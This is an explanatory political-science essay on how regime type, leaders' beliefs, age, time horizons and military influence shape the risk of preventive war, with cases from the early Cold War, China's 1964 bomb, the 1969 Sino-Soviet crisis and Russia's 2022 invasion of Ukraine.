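In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks classifies autocracies by whether other members of the elite can punish the leader and whether the people in power are civilians or soldiers.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Example | Disputes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elites, usually in a ruling party | Soviet Union after Stalin | About as few as democracies |
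| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in 1982 | More than democracies |
| Boss | Nobody, and the leader is a civilian | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | More than democracies |
| Strongman | Nobody, and the leader is a soldier | Egypt under Nasser | More than democracies |

Most machines are party-based regimes, while bosses and strongmen run personalist ones. No organised group can hold a boss or strongman to account for a bad decision, though any dictator can fall to a coup.

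Leaders who can be punished have more to fear from defeat. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, and their complaints included his recklessness abroad. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power after a disastrous eight-year war with Iran and then defeat in Kuwait.

The elite's view of force matters too. Weeks argues that officers are more pessimistic about diplomacy than civilians and may gain larger budgets from war. She thinks a civilian government in Argentina would have been more likely to take its claim to the Falklands to the United Nations, where many countries supported decolonisation. It would also have paid more attention to British politics when judging whether Britain would fight, instead of looking mainly at the forces nearby.

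Finally, a dictator who can ruin anyone's career is less likely to hear bad news. In the two-period example of preventive war, the declining state should attack only if its chance of winning now is above 0.6. If the true chance is 0.5, war is worth 0.8 and peace can be worth up to 1. But if frightened advisers report 0.7, the dictator values war at 1.2 and attacks. A politburo whose members have their own sources of information, and some protection from the leader, is more likely to catch the mistake.

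But being accountable to an elite does not always make a leader cautious, because the elite may want a war. Hein Goemans makes this objection in a published debate about Weeks's book (Reiter, Downes and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*). He argues that Argentina's president, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falklands partly because he feared that Admiral Anaya would overthrow him otherwise. Weeks replies that the junta's members had wanted the islands before they took power, so nobody had to frighten them into invading. On either account, Galtieri's colleagues could punish him for not invading.

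### What Weeks found

Weeks tested the theory with data on pairs of countries from roughly 1945 to 2000. For each pair and year, she recorded whether the first country started a militarised dispute with the second. Using pairs let her account for conditions that affect conflict between two particular countries, such as the distance between them.

Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than machines or democracies to start disputes. So were juntas, although the evidence about them is weaker. There was no significant difference between machines and democracies. This contradicts the common assumption that all dictatorships are more aggressive than democracies, though it does not prove that machines and democracies behave identically.

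Weeks also studied who won wars, using data going back to the interwar years. Machines won about as often as democracies, while bosses and strongmen were more likely to lose. This is some evidence for the argument about bad news, since a leader with poor information will start more wars he cannot win. But a leader who can survive defeat may also knowingly accept worse odds.

By Weeks's count, juntas lost three of their eight wars. In his review of her book, Alex Weisiger points out that Japan fought four of the eight and that Weeks counted only one of those, the Pacific War, as a defeat. If Japan also lost its war with China and its border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan, juntas lost five of eight. If Japan's four wars were one long unsuccessful war, juntas lost three of five. Either change makes juntas look about as bad at choosing wars as personalist dictators.

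Earlier research had found a similar pattern. In *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, Peceny and Butler (2004) reported that single-party regimes tended to be more peaceful than other autocracies and personalist regimes more prone to conflict. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on classifications by the political scientist Barbara Geddes and would share any errors in them.

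### Which regimes count as machines?

The four types cover only about two-fifths of the years of non-democratic rule in Weeks's data. The rest belong to new and unstable regimes, or to stable ones that Geddes left out, such as the Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979. Weisiger suggests that some of these could count as machines, since Iran's senior clerics and the Gulf's royal families can threaten a ruler. Including them might change the finding that machines are peaceful.

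In a preliminary check, Weisiger found that non-communist machines, such as Mexico, Kenya, Tanzania and Malaysia, mainly drove Weeks's result, even though communist governments account for 387 of the 627 years that Weeks classifies as machine rule. This weakens the alternative explanation that communists avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side, whatever the structure of their governments. It also makes the result a less reliable guide to the Soviet Union or China, which had more powerful armies and rivals.

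Researchers also disagree about who held power in some of these regimes. Weeks classifies Japan as a machine in 1931 and a junta by 1937. Alexander Downes objects that Japan's 1889 constitution already let the army or navy bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 the army started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, so calling Japan a machine attributes the war to a civilian elite that tried to stop it. Downes also questions whether Nasser was an unconstrained strongman in 1967, because his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. Weeks accepts that both cases are hard to code.

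Downes thinks civilian leaders who depend on the army need their own category. Such leaders may be common. In one dataset, the military carried out 260 of the 501 irregular removals of leaders for which the manner of removal could be identified, and juntas are too rare for all 260 to have happened under military rule.

### Measuring personal rule as it grows

Xi Jinping's China may have moved some way from a machine towards a boss regime, a gradual change that a single label misses. Weeks does reclassify a country when she thinks power has shifted, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, but her categories cannot explain why a regime goes to war in one year and not in another.

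Indices of personalisation replace the label with a score for each year. Researchers first record observable signs that a leader is taking control. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists some of the signs behind a widely used score:

- The leader personally controls the security services.
- The leader controls appointments to high office.
- The leader creates a paramilitary group.
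- Officers owe their promotion to loyalty alone.
- The leader purges the military.

No single sign is enough to measure personal rule, since an insecure leader may purge officers without gaining control of the officer corps. Researchers therefore use a statistical model to estimate the degree of personal rule, which can't be observed directly, from many imperfect signs together. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, uses dozens of features to estimate separate scores for personalism, party dominance and military rule, so a regime can score highly on party dominance even as its leader's personal power grows.

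Researchers can use yearly scores to test whether the same country starts more disputes as its leader gains power, instead of comparing different countries, such as Iraq and Mexico. But the scores measure a leader's control over institutions, and the theory also depends on whether ministers still dare to argue with the leader, which few outsiders can observe.

Yearly scores of personalism do not establish whether personal rule came before war or resulted from it. War can produce personal rule because it gives a leader an excuse to arrest rivals and expand the security services. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring personalism before a dispute begins, although a leader planning a war may start removing opponents years earlier. Similarly, military governments tend to arise in states that face threats to their territory, and their apparent aggressiveness disappears in some statistical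 models that control for those threats.

### Revolutionary leaders

Revolutions can produce leaders who are unusually willing to fight and unusually free to do so. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) defines a revolutionary government as one that overthrows or rejects the main existing institutions of its society. Leaders of successful revolutions are rarely cautious, and they have learned that violence can work. They also tend to destroy the institutions that might have restrained them.

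Colgan argues that oil makes revolutionary governments more dangerous. Oil revenue goes straight to the state, so a leader can buy weapons and political support without asking taxpayers for money. But a country that depends on oil exports has much to lose from a war that interrupts trade. He finds that oil has little effect on its own, but oil-rich states with revolutionary governments were more than three times as likely as other states to start a militarised dispute between 1945 and 2001.

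States in which oil exports made up at least a tenth of the economy started disputes 94% more often than other states, and were the targets of disputes 30% more often. Other countries do attack oil producers to take their oil, but this explains less of the pattern than oil producers' own tendency to start disputes.

*Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks 2014) argues that revolutions cause conflict partly by changing a country's political structure, in particular by leading to personal rule. If so, a revolution that leaves a committee in charge should be less dangerous than one that leaves a single ruler. *Revolutionary Pathways* (Colgan and Lucas 2017) separates the effects of the revolution, which creates uncertainty among other states, from those of the new leader's administration. The uncertainty should fade as neighbours get to know the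 new government, but a risk-taking leader may stay in power for decades.

Revolutions can also tempt other states to attack. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, Iran's new rulers had purged the army and were calling for revolution in Iraq. Saddam had reason to think that Iran was weak and to fear that it would grow stronger. He also had unchecked power and oil revenue, which other theories link to war, so the case supports several theories but doesn't show which one best explains the invasion.

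### Half-finished democracies

The transition to democracy can raise the risk of war, even though established democracies may be relatively peaceful. Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, find that this risk rises mainly when an autocracy becomes partly democratic and has weak political institutions. The risk is much lower for countries that complete the transition quickly. The transitional states also tend to start the wars themselves, so attacks by states exploiting their temporary weakness cannot fully explain the pattern.

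Nationalism is a quick way to win followers in countries where politicians need mass support but lack the parties, courts and independent press that normally organise political competition. Old elites may exaggerate a foreign threat to keep their position, and their rivals can then accuse them of doing too little about it. Each side has to sound tougher than the other, and a government may end up with a policy it never intended to carry out.

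Mansfield and Snyder see this process in Germany before 1914. The government told voters that enemies surrounded the country, and middle-class nationalists replied that more vigorous people should be allowed to deal with those enemies. To win back prestige, the government provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but the crises strengthened the alliance against Germany. Domestic competition helped create the danger that German leaders later hoped to escape through a preventive war.

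Weak institutions can also make the commitment problem worse, because a rival has little reason to trust a promise from one official if another can break it. In July 1914, the Austrian chief of staff wondered whether Germany's chancellor or its chief of staff was in charge.

Weitsman and Shambaugh's *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk* (2002) provides some support for a link between incomplete transitions to democracy and war. They find that in Europe between 1816 and 1992, democracies avoided risk, while states moving from autocracy to democracy took more risks than stable ones. But Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson objected in 2009 that the link depends heavily on a few wars during the break-up of the Ottoman Empire. Incomplete transitions may explain those wars and Germany's behaviour, even if the link does not hold generally.

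Scholars can each count the war of 1914 as support for their own theory because they classify Germany's government differently. Schweller counts it as authoritarian, Mansfield and Snyder as a partial democracy, and Downes as a civilian government that could not control its army. Weeks replies that it might be a junta.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Because dispute data do not identify preventive motives, these studies cannot rule out that a machine regime is reluctant to start disputes but willing to attack a rival about to overtake it. Ruling-party members who expect to govern for decades may care more about their country's long-term decline than an elected leader does.

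The Soviet Union had a strong preventive motive in 1969. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but still had few ways to deliver them. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri river and killed about 30 of them. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites.

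Leonid Brezhnev led the party but had to work with colleagues who had helped remove Khrushchev. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted a massive nuclear attack on China. Others feared it would lead to a long war, and some preferred a limited strike. By his account, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, was divided for months, and a warning from the embassy in Washington about the likely American reaction helped decide the matter. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai, China's premier, at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month.

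If Shevchenko is right, this is how a machine should work, because the leader could not order the attack alone and people who disagreed could say so. But his account is second-hand, and Moscow may have been spreading rumours of an attack to force China to negotiate. In that case, the Politburo was successfully using a threat, not restraining a plan for war.

The military risks might also have deterred a boss. China might have been able to hit a Soviet city with a surviving bomb, and its huge army could have fought for years. The United States, a democracy, considered attacking the same nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and also held back. Elite constraints probably made Soviet restraint more likely, but nobody can show that they were necessary.

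The same Politburo was much less cautious about weaker countries. It ordered the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 after long discussion. In December 1979 a few of its members, with an ailing Brezhnev's approval, decided to invade Afghanistan despite the doubts of the chief of the General Staff. The Soviet Union was a machine regime in both years, but far fewer people influenced the second decision.

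### Russia and Ukraine, 2022

Vladimir Putin could see reasons not to wait when he invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Western weapons and training had helped Ukraine's army improve greatly since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. In his speech announcing the invasion, Putin said Russia would not repeat the Soviet Union's mistake of failing to prepare for the German attack of 1941.

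Russia also faced a commitment problem, because a Ukrainian government that promised to stay out of NATO could not bind its successors. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Putin's envoy, Dmitry Kozak, had obtained such a provisional promise as the war began, but that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the report. If it is true, Putin may not have trusted the promise, or he may have wanted more than a neutral Ukraine.

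Putin's other statements and actions suggest that he wanted more than security. In 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 he claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. Ukraine could not threaten the survival of a country with thousands of nuclear weapons, and NATO was not close to admitting Ukraine. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the length of Russia's border with the alliance, Russia responded far less forcefully than it had in Ukraine. Putin seems to have feared losing the chance to control Ukraine more than an attack on Russia. That fear is a preventive motive in the broad sense, but it depended on an ambition that another Russian leader might not have shared.

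Personal rule best explains how Putin made the decision to invade Ukraine. Only a few people appear to have known the full plan. Three days before the invasion, he made his senior officials say on television that they supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and humiliated the head of foreign intelligence when he stumbled over his answer. Russia then tried to take Kyiv within days, with a force far too small to occupy a hostile country of around 40 million people. According to press reports, Russian intelligence officers had led the Kremlin to expect little resistance.

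This looks very much like the bad-news problem Weeks describes, but the error had sources other than fear of the dictator. Many American officials, who had no reason to flatter Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days. An elite able to challenge him might have received the same wrong estimate and approved the war.

Even so, more people would have had the chance to ask what Russia would do if Ukraine fought back. In his 2016 introduction to the roundtable, Dan Reiter wrote that a Russian elite with some power over the president could restrain Russian aggression without full democracy. The invasion is consistent with that view. The preventive motive helps explain why Putin preferred to act in 2022 instead of later, and personal rule helps explain how he could gamble on a quick victory without convincing anyone who could refuse.

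## Does it matter who the leader is?

A leader's beliefs probably affect whether a government seriously considers a preventive attack, but it is much harder to show that they determine whether the attack happens. The best-studied comparison is between John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who faced the same Chinese nuclear programme within two years and treated it differently. Researchers have also found average differences between old and young leaders, and between leaders with and without combat experience, but these are little help in predicting what a particular leader will do.

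### Beliefs about nuclear weapons

Whitlark (2021) argues in *All Options on the Table* that leaders' own beliefs, more than institutions or the balance of power, explain when governments choose preventive force against a nuclear programme. In her theory, as Volpe (2018) describes it in *Article Review 91*, a review of one of her earlier articles, leaders take office with a view about the spread of nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect each new nuclear state to bring accidents, crises and imitators, while optimists expect the fear of nuclear war to make everyone more cautious.

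In this theory, leaders ignore the military options only if they are optimists about nuclear weapons in general and also think this particular enemy can be deterred. An optimist who faces an expansionist enemy will still look at ways to attack.

Whitlark separates considering force from using it, so her theory can be right about a leader who never attacks anyone. She counts a leader as having considered an attack only after the leader takes some observable step, such as ordering officials to study whether it would work, which excludes idle talk.

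### Kennedy, Johnson and China's bomb

Kennedy had worried about the spread of nuclear weapons long before he became president. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what followed:

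- In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to coerce China, from propaganda and blockades to air strikes and a single nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic, but thought Soviet cooperation might make China give in quickly.
- In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.
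- Two weeks later, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional air attack. Their plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack too.
- In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying them, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

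William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Foster also mentioned the idea of an "accidental" bombing arranged with Moscow.

Johnson became president in November 1963 and kept Kennedy's main foreign policy advisers. On 15 September 1964 they recommended letting China test a bomb rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They left open the possibility of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting, or if the Soviet Union would join in. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later, but the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

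Whitlark calls Johnson a weak optimist who trusted nuclear deterrence and did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack. The comparison is attractive because so much else stayed the same. Even Bundy, who was still drawn to using force, stayed in his job, so a change of advisers cannot explain the change in policy.

### What else changed between 1963 and 1964?

Kennedy could hope in early 1963 that the Soviet Union would help, but by September 1964 Soviet leaders and diplomats had repeatedly refused to discuss it.

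President Johnson's government also had better analysis than Kennedy's. In October 1963 Robert Johnson, a planner in the State Department, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. He judged that China was likely to stay cautious because it would remain exposed to American nuclear weapons and could not strike back at the United States. Kennedy probably never saw this study. In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, on ways to attack the programme. He thought that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, that the United States might not know about every facility, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, his superior, Rostow (1964), told the White House that the study reflected a broad consensus among officials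 from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA. The president received a short summary of its conclusions.

Robert Johnson was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and thought a reactor at Baotou was making it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts knew about but considered far from ready. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have missed the Lanzhou plant.

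Johnson also had less time than Kennedy. Volpe suggests that Johnson may have reviewed Kennedy's options and decided it was too late to stop China. That explanation would not require the two presidents to have held different beliefs.

When Johnson decided not to attack China, the presidential election was seven weeks away and he was running as the peace candidate against the hawkish Barry Goldwater. He told a journalist that he could not let "Goldwater and Red China both get the bomb at the same time". He won easily in November but still did not attack, although China had no missiles that could reach the United States. The election may have made his decision easier, but it cannot explain why he kept to that decision afterwards. His wish to keep China out of the war in Vietnam is a better explanation, because it lasted beyond the election.

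The claim that Johnson never considered force is also doubtful. Kennedy had already ordered the feasibility studies, so Johnson didn't need to. Johnson approved an approach to Moscow that could have led to a joint attack. After China's nuclear test, he appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to study how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and it examined an attack on China as one option. Whitlark does not count this as considering force, because the committee had a wider purpose and its members were outside government. Excluding it is consistent with her definition, but makes the two presidents look more different than they were.

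Neither Kennedy nor Johnson attacked China's nuclear program. Kennedy raised the idea for ten months but had doubts about the one detailed proposal that we know he discussed. Comparing the two presidents gives fairly good evidence that Kennedy was more interested in preventive force than Johnson was, but only weak evidence that he would have used it. Burr and Richelson think nobody will ever know whether he would have.

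Other cases also raise doubts about the theory. Volpe points out that officials under George H. W. Bush ruled out force when North Korea's nuclear programme emerged, because even discussing it might have damaged their diplomacy. Several of them, including the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, were strong pessimists about nuclear weapons. Volpe adds that few American policymakers have been convinced optimists. If nearly all of them worry about the spread of nuclear weapons and hardly any of them attack, optimism cannot be the main reason attacks are rare.

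The theory may fit Iran better. Three presidents rejected Netanyahu's proposals for war before Trump accepted one, and *Trump's Nuclear Views* (2025) uses the president's own beliefs to explain the strikes of June 2025. But Iran was much weaker by then than when his predecessors were in office, so this comparison has the same problem as the one between Kennedy and Johnson.

### Age and military service

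Statistical studies don't depend on two or three famous leaders, but they have to measure simpler things than beliefs. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. They found that older leaders were generally more likely to start militarised disputes and to escalate them. The effect of age was largest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as the leader aged.

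In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2014) collected the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start disputes and wars. Former rebels have seen violence succeed, at least for themselves. For the other group, a plausible explanation is that military service makes people comfortable with force, while combat teaches them the harm it does. In *Why Leaders Fight*, Horowitz, Stam and Ellis (2015) examine which other life experiences make leaders inclined to take risks.

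War on the Rocks' *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a review of the book, complains that nobody should have needed to prove that leaders matter. But this is harder to prove than it seems, because leaders do not come to power at random. Suppose that voters prefer older leaders when war seems likely:

| | Chance of a dispute under a younger leader | Chance of a dispute under an older leader | Share of years with an older leader |
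|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous years | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Calm years | 2% | 1% | 25% |

Older leaders are less likely to have disputes in both dangerous and calm years. Yet if the two kinds of year are equally common, older leaders have disputes in 6.25% of their years in office and younger ones in 4%. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that age makes leaders aggressive. Controlling for danger would solve the problem only if the data measured everything that frightened the voters.

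*Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) tried to get around this by studying very close elections between candidates of very different ages. When a few votes decide the winner, the result is almost random, so countries that narrowly chose the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose the younger one. Countries that chose the older candidate were much less likely to enter a military conflict, the opposite of the general pattern in the 2005 study. This fits findings in psychology and criminology that people become less aggressive as they age.

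For democracies, the newer result is more convincing because its method directly addresses the selection problem. It does not refute the findings about autocracies, which hold no elections of this kind. Bertoli and colleagues also found larger effects in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party controlled the legislature. A leader's personal qualities should matter more where fewer people can block the leader's decisions.

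The same method shows that other differences between candidates matter. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager 2019) found that countries became more aggressive after narrowly electing a right-wing president. They also became much more likely to start disputes after electing a challenger from outside the governing party, especially in the first year.

But even if chance decided close elections, comparing their winners would not isolate the effect of age. Bertoli and Hazlett explain in *Seeing Like a District* (2025) that these studies measure the effect of electing one type of candidate instead of another. Older candidates may also be more experienced, richer or more conservative, so electing one can change more than the leader's age. Close contests can even create such differences. If voters dislike old age, an older candidate who nearly ties with a younger one probably has some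 other strength, such as a long record in foreign policy. The results still help predict what will happen when the older candidate wins, but they cannot show that the same politician would have been more warlike 20 years earlier.

### Leaders who will soon be gone

A leader's time horizon matters too. In the two-period example, war now is worth 0.5 + 0.7*s* to a leader who gives the second period a weight of *s*, so the leader attacks only if *s* is above about 0.71. A leader who has an even chance of staying in office and cares about nothing after leaving it has an *s* of 0.5, and so values war at 0.85 and keeps the peace.

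Most leaders care at least a little about what happens after they leave office. If this leader weights the years out of office by *c*, then *s* is 0.5 + 0.5*c*, and the leader attacks if *c* is above about 0.43. A leader who is certain to leave would attack only if *c* were above 0.71. So a final-term president who cares about their legacy may be more likely to attack a rising rival than one who cares little about what happens after leaving office.

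A short time horizon also reduces how much the rising state must concede to keep the peace. The rising state can satisfy the leader with the even chance by giving up 0.85 of the province's yield in the first period. Giving up the whole yield in that period would not satisfy a leader who cared about both periods equally.

In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein uses time horizons to explain why declining great powers have often cooperated with rising ones. Trade and diplomatic help are valuable now, while the threat is distant and uncertain, so leaders put off dealing with it. This helps explain why there have been fewer preventive wars than the standard theory predicts. But this explanation applies only when the shift in power is far away. A president who expects the shift within the current term will still be in office to suffer the consequences, which is one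 reason forecasts of when AGI will arrive could matter politically.

Term limits are an imperfect test because they both fix the date by which a leader must leave and free the leader from the next election, and these can have opposite effects. Suppose a president who can run again weighs the losses from a war three times as heavily as the gains, because voters may punish heavy losses, while a president who cannot run again weighs the two equally.

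| President | Weight on the second period | Value of war now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can run again | 0.8 | 0.66 | Peace |
| Cannot run again, cares about what follows | 0.8 | 1.06 | War |
| Cannot run again, cares little about what follows | 0.3 | 0.71 | Peace |

Whether a leader can run again seems to affect the likelihood of conflict, on average. In *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (2014), the economists Paola Conconi, Nicolas Sahuguet and Maurizio Zanardi found that in democracies with a two-term limit, conflicts were less likely in a leader's first term than in the last. They also found that democracies whose leaders could not run again were about as likely to fight each other as autocracies were.

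These findings cover conflicts of every kind, but a short time horizon should matter most for preventive war. Leaders in their last term are free from voters, but they are also older and more experienced than other leaders, and popular enough to have won twice. Recent American presidents show no consistent pattern. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in his first term and refused to bomb Syria's reactor in his second, while Trump attacked Iran's nuclear programme only in his second.

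### Predicting what one leader will do

Preventive attacks are so rare that even a strong risk factor leaves the risk low. If an average leader has a 2% chance of starting a serious dispute each year, and some trait doubles it, the chance over four years rises from about 8% to 15%. The trait matters a great deal when comparing hundreds of leaders, but any one leader who has it will probably still not start a serious dispute. The chance of a preventive war would be much lower still.

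A leader's traits can also support conflicting predictions. Kennedy was 46 in 1963 and had commanded a torpedo boat in combat. Johnson was nine years older, and his only combat experience was one flight as an observer. The 2005 study of age and the research on military service would both suggest that Johnson was more likely to use force, while the study of close elections would suggest that Kennedy was. Kennedy was keener than Johnson on attacking China's nuclear programme, but Johnson sent American combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Putin was 69 when he invaded Ukraine, though older personalist rulers are supposed to be less dangerous. These cases don't refute the averages, which allow for many exceptions. Studies of close elections are also a poor guide to Xi Jinping, who is 73 and has never had to win a close election.

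A leader's statements about the particular threat before taking office are better evidence than age or military service, because the leader then had less need to bluff a foreign government or justify a decision. Orders to plan an attack are even better evidence, but governments usually hide them. Foster's account of Kennedy's thinking remained secret until 1994.

Outsiders at the time had one clue, a column from the autumn of 1963 by Stewart Alsop, who had access to Kennedy's advisers. Alsop reported that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from getting the bomb by whatever means necessary. He was right that they were interested in an attack, but a Chinese official who read the column as a forecast would have wrongly expected a war.

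## Do armed forces push for preventive war?

Some armed forces have pushed for preventive war, as American air force generals did in the early Cold War. But in most crises American officers have been no more eager than civilians to start fighting, and before the attack on Iran in February 2026 the most senior American general warned President Trump about the risks. Officers' advice depends on how they expect the war to go and how it would affect their own service.

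### Why officers might prefer to fight now

In 1984 the political scientists Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera each published work on why armed forces favour attack even when defence would serve the country better. Posen argued that offensive operations let armed forces follow their own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, justify bigger budgets, and are harder for civilians to supervise. Snyder and Van Evera studied the armies of 1914, whose generals greatly overrated the advantages of attacking. Van Evera argued that this belief encourages preventive war, because a temporary advantage is worth more to a country that expects attacks to succeed.

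Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in 1994 and revised it for *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Kenneth Waltz. He gives five reasons why officers should like preventive war more than civilians do:

1. People who choose a military career, and then spend it preparing for war, tend to think that war is coming and that diplomacy will fail.
2. Officers learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, so they give less weight to diplomatic, moral and domestic costs.
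3. They prefer offensive and decisive operations, which let them use their standard plans under conditions they control.
4. They plan one stage at a time and concentrate on the war itself.
5. They regard the postwar world as the politicians' job.

A simple example illustrates the first two reasons. Suppose a country would suffer 10 units of losses in a war now and 30 in a later war against a stronger enemy. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a later war expects to lose 6 by waiting, and so waits. Someone who puts the chance at 80% expects to lose 24 by waiting, and so attacks. Attacking now gives the lower expected losses whenever the chance of a later war is above one in three.

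Now suppose that starting the war would do another 10 in damage through lost allies, protests and the occupation of a ruined country. Anyone who counts this damage should attack only if the chance of a later war is above two in three. If a general and a minister agree that the chance is one in two, but the general ignores the political damage, only the general will want to attack.

Waltz replies that military leaders are no more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis. Sagan accepts that this may be true of military interventions in general, but he disagrees about preventive war. He treats the United States as a hard test for his theory, because its officers are highly professional and civilians control them firmly. If American officers favoured preventive war, he expects the problem to be worse elsewhere.

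### The American debate, 1945 to 1954

In September 1945, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a top-secret report that a "misguided and perilous idea of avoiding an aggressive attitude" must not lead the United States to let an enemy strike first. They wanted to be ready to act once hostile forces were gathering, which could mean either pre-emption or prevention. The historian Gentile notes that American leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because striking first offended a powerful national ideal.

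The argument became more urgent after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how American officials saw their nuclear lead as losing value every year. He found that the idea of using it while it lasted had spread well beyond the air force. The mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both supported preventive war in these years, as did Francis Matthews, the civilian secretary of the navy, who publicly called for one in August 1950.

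Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, soon went further. He told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. Truman removed him in September 1950 and, the same month, told Americans in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

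By then the government had already examined and rejected the idea. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, completed in April 1950, reports the supporters' argument that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its full force only because that suited it. Some supporters added that the free world could probably not mobilise its resources against Soviet expansion without the crisis of a war. *NSC 68* calls this point about mobilisation powerful but rejects an attack on both moral and military grounds. It argues that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It allows an exception for pre-emption, meaning a strike made when a Soviet attack is under way or about to begin.

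That military objection came partly from officers themselves. In May 1949 a committee under an air force general, Hubert Harmon, had concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself bring surrender. The objection was also temporary, because the drafters recommended a rapid military build-up that would leave the United States much better able to win.

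Air force generals continued to support preventive war in private. Sagan names six who expressed sympathy for it, including Curtis LeMay, Hoyt Vandenberg and Nathan Twining. In August 1953 Twining warned the other chiefs that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". He wanted the armed forces to be ready, before that happened, to support decisions that might lead to general war.

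About the same time, the Air War College was working on a study called Project Control. It proposed that the United States take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, received it enthusiastically in July 1954. State Department officials complained that it was just another version of preventive war.

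President Eisenhower took the argument for preventive war seriously. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race would drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Americans might then have to consider, he wrote, whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best available moment. But he doubted that war was inevitable, and he hoped that the Soviet system would eventually fall from within. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine that they had destroyed Moscow, Leningrad and the other centres of Soviet power. He then asked what they would do with the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok, which would be starving and without a government.

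By November 1954, official policy prohibited preventive war. Radford acknowledged this but told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

Sagan concludes that the military case for preventive war might have prevailed if Truman and Eisenhower had not had broader political and moral objections, though he does not claim that the United States nearly attacked. The best evidence for a military bias is that the generals kept raising the subject after two presidents had rejected it. The number of military papers is weaker evidence, because military staffs are supposed to write plans for unlikely wars, while civilians who consider the same idea informally may leave no record.

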